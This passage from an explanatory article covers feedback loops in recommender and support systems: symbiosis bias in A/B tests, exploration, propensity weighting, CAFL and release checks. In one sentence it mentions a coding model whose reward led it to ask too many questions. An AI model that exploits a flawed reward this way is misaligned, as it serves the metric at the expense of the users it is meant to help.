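These comparisons require logging more than clicks. For each exposure, the log should include the model version, the full list shown, each item's position and propensity, and whether the system made the choice at random. It should also record whether the person followed a suggestion or searched for the item. For labels from staff, it should record whether they had already seen the system's suggestion, since suggestions can change the labels people choose.

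The operator can then calculate how much of each training set the system may have influenced. If that share rises from 40% to 80% in a year, the share of independent data has fallen from 60% to 20%. The operator can also test each new version separately on influenced and independent examples. A version that improves only on the influenced examples may be getting better at predicting earlier versions' outputs rather than what people need.

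Such records show where the system could have influenced the data, but not how strongly it did. They can also miss indirect influence. *Challenges in Search on Streaming Services* (Lamkhede and Das, 2019) reported that more than 20% of discovery on Netflix (streaming something the user had not watched there before) came through search. A log would mark these choices as the viewer's own, but she may have searched for a film because she noticed it on her home page a week earlier. People who search also differ from those who follow suggestions, so their data are not a random sample.

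### When both versions learn from one log

An A/B test can give the wrong result if both versions train on a shared log. Suppose version B of the help desk assistant sometimes recommends unfamiliar articles, while version A never does. Several of these articles turn out to be good, B's users click on them, and the clicks enter the shared log. A then learns to recommend the same articles without the risk of testing them on its own users.

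Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. In a simplified form of their model, a version's click rate is a base rate plus a benefit from its training data. Suppose the base rates are 34 clicks per 100 searches for A and 36 for B. The training data add 6 clicks if everyone uses A and 14 if everyone uses B.

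When each version serves half of the users, the pooled log adds half of each benefit to both versions, for a gain of 3 + 7 = 10 clicks each. With separate logs, A gains only the 3 clicks from its own log, and B gains only the 7 from its own.

| Design | Version A | Version B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same version | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Half use each, pooled log | 44 | 46 | 2 |
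| Half use each, separate logs | 37 | 43 | 6 |

The pooled test shows only a small part of B's advantage. If the company decides that a lead of 2 isn't worth the trouble and drops B, exploration stops and A's click rate falls from 44 to 40. The test can even put the worse version ahead. If exploring lowered B's click rate by another 3, A would lead the pooled test by 1, although B would still be better by 7 if everyone used it.

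Separate logs stop version A from learning from version B's discoveries, but each version still learns from its own effects. Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should keep the feedback from a version's own effects, because it would also occur if the company released that version to everyone.

Separate logs leave each version with less data, which in the example makes B's lead 6 instead of 10. Unequal groups make the problem worse. If B has 5% of users and A has 95%, A gets 19 times as much data, and B appears to be 3 clicks worse. Brennan and colleagues describe a three-way split that avoids this. B gets 5% of users, A gets a comparison group of 5%, and the remaining 90% use A but are left out of the analysis. If each test version trains only on its own 5%, B leads by 2.4, so the test picks the right version but still underestimates its lead. Real models often gain less from each additional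 batch of data, so the loss from splitting may be smaller than in this example.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) states that full isolation is often infeasible. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the pooled log but weighting each example by how likely it would have been to arise under the version being trained. If version B promotes long videos, version A's training would give less weight to the extra long-video examples. Another model has to estimate these probabilities, which Brennan and colleagues think may be difficult.

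Separating the training sets may not be enough either. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that two versions can also affect each other through shared behavioural features, such as click counts that both models use to rank items. Even when the versions don't affect each other, a test will mislead if it measures the wrong reaction, as OpenAI's did before the GPT-4o update.

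### How large the leak can be

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users and a catalogue that grew to 1,000 items. They tested four recommenders in pairs, including one that chose at random and one with exact information about what each user would like. Pooling distorted the results in most cases, and in the worst cases it made the rate at which users accepted a recommender's suggestions look almost ten times too high.

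Separate logs and two other designs reduced this error. One split the items as well as the users, so each version could recommend only its own half of the catalogue. This worked best in the main comparison, but each version had fewer items to offer. The other design assigned each cluster of similar users to a single version. It worked least well and gave less precise estimates, but it did not deprive either version of data.

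The team also examined a live test on a recommender with millions of users. Some countries received a new version that promoted recently published items more strongly. In countries that kept the old version, engagement with recent items was higher where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the countries with the new version, as we would expect if the old version was learning from the new one's exploration. Among countries with the new version, overlap made almost no difference, which suggests that it was mainly the old version that benefited from the other's data.

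The evidence from live use is a correlation between countries, which the researchers say does not rigorously establish the effect. Countries with similar tastes may also respond similarly to the same new releases.

### Loops between two teams' systems

A/B tests can also miss hidden loops between systems that different teams run. Spotify has multiple recommenders with different owners and goals, according to an abstract in *Accepted Contributions* (2023) from RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. Scale Events reports in its write-up of a Netflix talk that Netflix also has many recommenders and could therefore have many unintended feedback loops.

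Suppose a streaming company's home-page team gives half of the viewers a new home page that promotes thrillers, and thrillers' share of their viewing rises by 6 percentage points. The search model trains on everyone's viewing, so it starts to rank thrillers higher, which adds another 3 points in both groups. When the home-page team compares the groups, it finds a difference of only 6 points because the effect of search cancels out. If the company gives the new home page to everybody, the search effect may double, for a total rise of 12 points.

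The search team's tests don't reveal the loop either. When the team compares two versions of search, both groups of viewers come from the same mix of home pages, so the home page's influence cancels out.

A joint experiment could measure the whole effect. One group of viewers would get the new home page and a search model trained only on that group's data. Another would get the old home page and its own search model. The teams would need to keep the groups separate long enough for the home page and search model to affect each other, and each search model would have less training data.

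But first they have to know that the systems are connected. Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that use another model's output without its owners' knowledge. They suggest restricting access to a model's output and using software that traces which systems depend on which data. These measures can uncover a shared file, but not a connection that runs through people, as when a viewer sees a film on the home page and later searches for it.

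Netflix staff discussed these measurement problems in a talk at the same 2023 conference. According to the RecSys abstract, companies underestimate the damage from feedback loops because it is hard to measure, and traditional A/B tests have trouble capturing the full effect. The speakers proposed replacing long experiments with offline tests and supported the proposal with a simulation using real data.

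*Implementing and Maintaining Feedback Loops in Recommendation Systems* (Tong, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), a patent application, describes a way to predict how a feedback loop will deteriorate. The company identifies offline measurements that tend to accompany harmful loops and trains a model on that relationship. This could give a warning months before a live test would. But the model needs past examples of damage to learn from. If these come from a simulation, its predictions depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people choose, and if they come from live systems, someone must already have measured the damage by one of the slower methods.

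## Methods that weaken the loop

Random exposures can reveal a feedback loop, and they can also weaken it if the operator trains on them. Operators can also weaken the loop without changing what the system displays, by adjusting how much each response counts in training, adding data from outside the loop, or stopping a bad version before release.

### Showing uncertain items

The simplest form of exploration picks an item at random for a fixed share of requests. Suppose the help desk shows its leading article in 95% of VPN searches, and 40% of people click on it. In the other 5%, it shows a random article from a list of 20, and only 10% click. The help desk immediately loses 1.5 clicks per 100 searches, and it gains only if the list contains a better article. If it finds one that 50% of people click on and makes it the new leader, the other 95 searches bring in 9.5 more clicks.

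Exploration is more efficient when the system concentrates on items it knows little about. Under one common rule, the system calculates a plausible upper limit for each item's click rate, such as the observed rate plus two standard errors, and shows the item with the highest limit.

| Article | Clicks | Exposures | Click rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 1,000 | 40% | 43% |
| B | 3 | 10 | 30% | 59% |
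| C | 5 | 50 | 10% | 18% |

The system shows B because its click rate is still uncertain after only ten exposures. If B's click rate is still 30% after 100 exposures, its upper limit falls to 39% and the system goes back to showing A. It doesn't show C, whereas random display would keep showing C in some searches. Thompson sampling works similarly, but it randomly draws a plausible click rate for each article and shows the article with the highest draw.

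Both rules depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. If the model rates an article as useless and underestimates the uncertainty of that rating, the system will hardly ever test the article. Neural networks do not provide uncertainty estimates automatically, so Su, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a method called the Neural Linear Bandit in their paper on the long-term value of exploration. The method keeps the network and calculates uncertainty only for a simple linear model on top of it, so developers can add exploration to an existing ranking system.

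### Live tests of exploration

Su, Chen and colleagues report that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find no effect on engagement, or a negative one. Symbiosis bias can contribute to this, because any immediate loss in engagement from exploration falls only on the group that explores. The researchers therefore designed experiments to measure how exploration affects a platform's collection of content, and ran them live on one of the largest short-form video platforms. They then linked growth in that collection to users' long-term experience.

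Exploration can also benefit the person who sees the unfamiliar item. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this at Google on an unnamed platform with billions of users. The existing recommender chose candidates from 10 million items and already picked some at random. The team compared three changes. The first spread the recommender's choices more evenly over all items. The second quadrupled the training reward when a user enjoyed an item on a topic they had not engaged with in the past seven days. The third kept this bonus and also marked such discoveries in the user's history, so that the model could use them.

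Before the live tests, the team measured each version on logged data. Diversity here is the share of pairs of recommended items that differ in topic. Serendipity is the share of recommendations that users enjoyed and whose topic was new to them.

| Version | Accuracy | Diversity | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| More even choices | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 |
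| Bonus for new interests | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 |
| Bonus and marked history | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 |

All three changes made recommendations more diverse and less accurate. In live use, making choices more even did not significantly improve the platform's main measure of enjoyment, and results were slightly worse at the strength shown in the table. The bonus significantly improved that measure over six weeks. Users in that group also engaged with more topics than the control group, and the gap grew during the experiment. In a two-week test, marking the history improved enjoyment further, and more occasional users became regular ones. The paper charts the sizes of these live gains.

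Chen and colleagues suggest that serendipity explains the difference, since diversity was almost the same in all three versions. However, a bonus for unfamiliar creators instead of unfamiliar topics increased serendipity in the logged data but had no effect on enjoyment in live use. The experiments also can't show whether the recommendations revealed interests people already had or created new ones.

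### What exploration does to the log

Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*, examined the data that exploration produces. They used records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown readers randomly chosen news articles. To imitate the log of a particular recommender, they kept only the records in which it would have picked the article the reader saw. The recommender learned from each record they kept.

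They then trained two standard ranking methods, BPR and WARP, on 80% of each log and tested them on the rest. In the version with exploration, the recommender chose articles at random, with higher-scoring articles more likely to be chosen. The table gives ranking accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Recommender behind the log | BPR, no exploration | WARP, no exploration | BPR, exploration | WARP, exploration |
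|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.222 | 0.240 | 0.212 | 0.228 |
| Most popular | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.783 |
| BPR | 0.852 | 0.839 | 0.796 | 0.797 |
| WARP | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.583 | 0.584 |

Without exploration, both methods appeared more than three times as accurate on a recommender's own log as on the random one. Exploration lowered the scores, bringing them closer to the random benchmark, most of all for WARP. Part of this drop may reflect a more accurate test, because concentrated exposure inflates such scores. Jadidinejad and colleagues treat the drop as a loss of performance and suggest a better exploration method.

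The researchers also point out that BPR beats WARP on BPR's log while WARP beats BPR on the random log. This reversal could be noise. The gaps are only 0.013 and 0.018, and the random log's scores differ by about 0.01 between the two settings even though exploration cannot change a recommender that already chooses at random.

### Giving rare responses more weight

Propensity weighting corrects the log after the fact. It needs the probability that each response could have entered the log, such as the chance that a person looked at an article. The method divides each response by that probability and averages the results over all *N* opportunities, counting missing responses as zero:

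estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ (response / propensity).

In the earlier example of position bias, article A at rank 1 received 24 clicks per 100 searches and article B at rank 3 received 15. People looked at rank 1 in 80% of searches and at rank 3 in 30%. Weighting gives

24 / 0.8 = 30 for A and 15 / 0.3 = 50 for B,

which are the true percentages of people who find each article useful. The correction restores the right order without changing what anybody sees.

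*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) explains why inverse propensity weighting works for ratings as well as clicks. A response with value *y* that enters the log with probability *p* counts as *y*/*p* when it appears and as zero otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore *p* × *y*/*p* = *y*, as if nothing were missing.

They tested the method on a partly artificial film data set in which they knew every rating. They hid about 95% of the ratings in a pattern modelled on real data and compared two flawed sets of predictions. The first set gave five stars to many films that users would rate at one star, and the second gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which wrongly ranked the first set as better, because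 one-star ratings were rarely logged. The weighted estimates matched the true errors on average.

Weighting can also work despite some careless clicking. Suppose that among people who look at an article, 90% of those it would help and 10% of those it would not help click on it. A's corrected click rate becomes 34% and B's 50%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16 but B still leads. Joachims and colleagues prove that, given enough data, noise of this kind never changes the order, provided it is the same at every rank. But suppose A is the top result, and 40% of the people it would not help click on it because they trust its position. A's corrected rate then rises to 55%, and it overtakes B.

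### One click that counts as a hundred

If the assistant shows an article in 1% of searches, the article has a propensity of 0.01 and each click on it counts as 100. Suppose 60% of the people who see it click. Over 1,000 searches, we would expect ten exposures and six clicks, which gives the correct estimate of 60%. But the number of clicks typically varies by two or three, and each click moves the estimate by 10 percentage points.

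Part of this noise comes from the number of exposures. If the article happens to get 15 exposures and nine clicks, the estimate is 90%, although 60% of the people who saw it clicked. Schnabel and colleagues describe a *self-normalised* version that divides by the total weight of the exposures instead of the number of searches, which here gives 900/1,500, or 60%. This version has a small bias, but its estimates often vary less. In one of their tests, it cut the typical variation in the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012 stars.

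*Clipping* sets a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.05, no click can count as more than 20 clicks. The article's estimate then typically varies by 5 percentage points instead of 24, but it centres on 12% instead of 60%. Clipping makes estimates more stable but too low on average for items that the system seldom showed, which the loop already underrates. A minimum of 1 removes the correction.

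Clipping still helps when data are scarce. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, ordinary training beat full weighting on small data sets, and clipping improved the weighted method. With more data, the weighted method approached the performance of a model trained on complete human judgements.

### Wrong weights and hidden reasons

The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that propensity weighting removes bias only if the propensities are right, and that checking them is an open problem outside simple cases such as position. If people actually look at rank 3 in half of searches, the correct estimate for B is 15 / 0.5 = 30, and the help desk has been overrating B by 20 points.

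An average propensity can produce a wrong estimate even when the average is correct. Suppose half of the searchers have an urgent problem. They look at rank 3 in 50% of their searches, and B helps 80% of them. The others look at rank 3 in 10% of their searches, and B helps 20% of them. Overall, people look at rank 3 in 30% of searches, and B helps 50% of them. The log would contain 21 clicks per 100 searches, and dividing that rate by the average propensity of 0.3 would give an estimate of 70% instead of 50%. If the log recorded urgency, the help desk could weight each group separately and get the right answer.

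Exploration makes weighting more reliable, because a company that chooses items at random can log the exact probability of each choice. A rule that always shows the item with the highest score or the highest upper confidence bound gives every other item zero probability of being shown, and weighting cannot correct for that. Thompson sampling avoids this problem when its random draws give each item some chance of being shown.

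### Weighting on Baidu's search log

Most published tests of weighting for search use simulated clicks. A data set from the Chinese search engine Baidu allows a more realistic test, since it contains more than 1.2 billion real search sessions and expert judgements of the results for about 7,000 queries. Zou and colleagues, who released it, found that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

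*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that result. A random ordering scored higher than every method in the original comparison. More than 20% of the documents in the data were placeholders, such as a box listing what other people had searched for. The original team also took its position propensities from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users.

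After cleaning the data and repeating the comparison with better models, Hager and colleagues found that correcting for position bias reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The choice of training objective and input features made a larger difference. Position bias was clearly present in the data, so its absence can't explain the result.

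Corrections based only on position may have missed other biases. Only 12.7% of the expert-judged queries appeared in the click data used for training, and experts may prefer different results than ordinary users do. The study is therefore weak evidence that weighting failed Baidu's users, though it strongly suggests that success in simulations does not guarantee a better search engine.

### Adjusting for the system's own predictions

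Ordinary weighting treats the log as one batch, although in a loop each batch depends on earlier ones. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, by Krauth, Wang and Jordan, proposes a correction called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). It aims to estimate how people would respond if the system showed an item regardless of their earlier behaviour.

Suppose 50 viewers would give a drama five stars and another 50 would give it one, so the true average is 3. The system has correctly predicted from earlier ratings who likes dramas. It shows the film to each predicted fan with 80% probability and to everyone else with 20% probability. It collects about 40 five-star and 10 one-star ratings, which average 4.2.

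Among viewers with the same prediction, however, chance alone decided who saw the film. Dividing the number of ratings by the matching probability gives 40/0.8 = 50 five-star ratings and 10/0.2 = 50 one-star ratings, and the average returns to 3. Under the paper's assumptions, earlier ratings can influence what the system shows only through its predictions, so adjusting for the predictions accounts for all of that influence, and the company doesn't need to know why some viewers like dramas. The company can calculate the probabilities exactly because it designed the rule that turns predictions into recommendations.

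This basic version requires every possible recommendation to have a nonzero chance of being shown in every round. Many services violate that condition because they never recommend the same item to a person twice. CAFL handles this by using the response from the round in which an item was eligible for later rounds in which it was not. The extended method requires a nonzero chance in only one round, but it also assumes that a person responds to an item the same way whenever she sees it, and that showing one item does not affect responses to other items in the same round.

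The company can meet the condition on probabilities by adding exploration, but constant responses are harder to guarantee. The theory assumes that recommendations reveal people's real preferences without altering them, while the experiment on X found that a feed can change political views. According to the paper, CAFL can include preferences that vary over time, but the company would then need a correct model of how they vary. If earlier recommendations caused the change, the company would also have to model that effect.

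### CAFL in simulations

The researchers tested CAFL only in simulations. In two of them, it predicted ratings more accurately than the same recommender without the correction. A recommender trained on randomly chosen items usually did better still, so CAFL gave only part of the benefit of random data.

In a third simulation, 3,000 users each received one item per round from a catalogue of 1,000, and the recommenders trained on the first 20 rounds.

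| Correction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 2.001 |
| Less weight for popular items | 1.990 |
| Earlier method by Pan and colleagues | 1.896 |
| CAFL | 1.818 |

CAFL reduced the error by 9%. Simply giving popular items less weight achieved almost nothing.

CAFL had mixed effects on similarity between users. In a simulation based on real film ratings, the loop made users' recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced this effect. The other simulation was adapted from one in which Chaney and colleagues had found that repeated training made users more alike. In the adapted version, the uncorrected loop produced less similarity than learning from random data, and CAFL increased similarity. The two teams used different recommenders and measures, so their results do not directly conflict. But because CAFL increased similarity in one simulation, an operator who wants varied recommendations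 cannot assume that removing the loop's bias will produce them.

### Mixing old data with new

Keeping old data limits the harm one bad round of training can do. It reduces random errors, as the simulations of generative models showed, and it improved Airbnb's retriever on both old and recent cases. But it slows the system's response to real change. If an article helped 60% of people before the VPN supplier redesigned its login window and helps 20% now, a model trained on equal amounts of old and new data will estimate 40%.

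Older versions of the system also influenced the old data. If responses in last year's log and this year's are biased towards the same articles, mixing the logs will keep that bias. To reduce an error towards zero, the training data must include examples that the system has not influenced.

The multiplier *k* from the opening example shows how many it takes. Suppose a share *m* of the training data is independent and carries no error, and errors average out in proportion to the mix. Each version then passes on

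(1 − *m*) × *k*

of its error instead of *k*. The error shrinks if *m* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*. With *k* at 1.2, the threshold is about 17%. An initial error of 5 points grows to 31 after ten versions with no independent data and to about 11 with a 10% share, but it falls to about 3 with a 20% share.

### Data the system has not influenced

Few companies would show random articles to 17% of their users. A company could instead choose 1% of exposures at random and count each about 20 times in training, which gives them the same total influence. Weighting so few exposures this heavily adds noise, as it does with clicks that have very low propensities.

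The company can also combine the two kinds of data, using the large ordinary log to train the model on how articles compare and the small random sample to correct its estimates. Suppose the model overestimates every article's click rate by 10 points. With about 1,000 random exposures, the company could measure the average error to within 3 points and subtract it from every estimate. If the error varies between articles, a single correction will not be enough, and the company will need a larger sample.

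*Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) considers systems with many biased ratings, a few unbiased ones, and hidden factors that affect which ratings people give. It shows that using the unbiased ratings only to choose settings for the propensity model leaves bias in the result, and proposes including them in the training objective so that they directly affect the weights given to the biased ratings.

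A help desk can get independent data by having staff label tickets before they see the assistant's suggestions. This takes staff time but, unlike leaving patients without a risk score, withholds nothing from customers. The labels are still not fully independent if staff have picked up the assistant's labeling patterns.

### Checks that can block a release

A company can refuse to release a version that does badly on a measure outside its reward. For Cursor's Composer, that measure was the count of attempted edits, which revealed that the reward encouraged the model to ask too many questions. For a support assistant, suitable measures include repeat contact within three days and the share of exposures that go to the ten most-shown articles.

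A rule that blocks worse versions of a system needs to compare each new version with a fixed baseline. If the rule only blocks versions that solve at least 2 percentage points fewer problems than the current one, a version that is 1 point worse will pass. After ten such updates, the system will be 10 points worse than the original.

A check also becomes less reliable when a team can attempt it repeatedly. If a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test, and the team submits 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team is then selecting for versions that pass the test, even though no reward includes it. Keeping some test cases secret and limiting the number of attempts make it less likely that a harmful version will pass.

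The best measures are often slow. If a company updates its system every five hours, waiting three days to count repeat contacts would delay about 14 updates. The company could release frequent versions to a small group and wait for the slow measure before releasing one to everyone, but the frequent versions would still influence the data from that group.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

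Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act will apply to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers will have to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't prescribe a method or set a numerical limit.

High-risk uses include credit scoring and hiring, but generally not ordinary video recommenders or IT help desks. The wording clearly covers a system that updates itself in use, but it is less clear how it applies when a developer periodically trains a replacement on the old system's log, even though the loop may be just as strong.

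The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In 2022, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. The agency's guidance of December 2024 explains how this works for devices that use AI.

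How well a plan works depends on its tests. Suppose a plan allows a hospital to refit its risk score every year as long as the new version is accurate on recent patients. The harmful second version in the earlier hospital example would pass, because it matched the records of treated patients. To prevent this, the plan would have to require treatment records or a comparison group.

### A reward that measures the wrong thing

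All these methods can weaken the loop while the system gets worse at its job. For example, a support assistant might have two possible answers to a common question, and the company might count every customer who doesn't ask for a human agent as a success, including those who give up.

| Answer | Problem solved | Customer gives up silently | Customer asks for a person | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
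| X | 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Y | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Exploration would show both answers often enough to compare them fairly. Propensity weighting and CAFL would correct for how often the assistant had shown each one, and a random sample would confirm the estimates. All of these methods would correctly show that X has the higher recorded success rate, so the company would choose X even though it solves fewer problems. A release check could catch the mistake, but only if the company asks customers who left without responding whether the answer worked.
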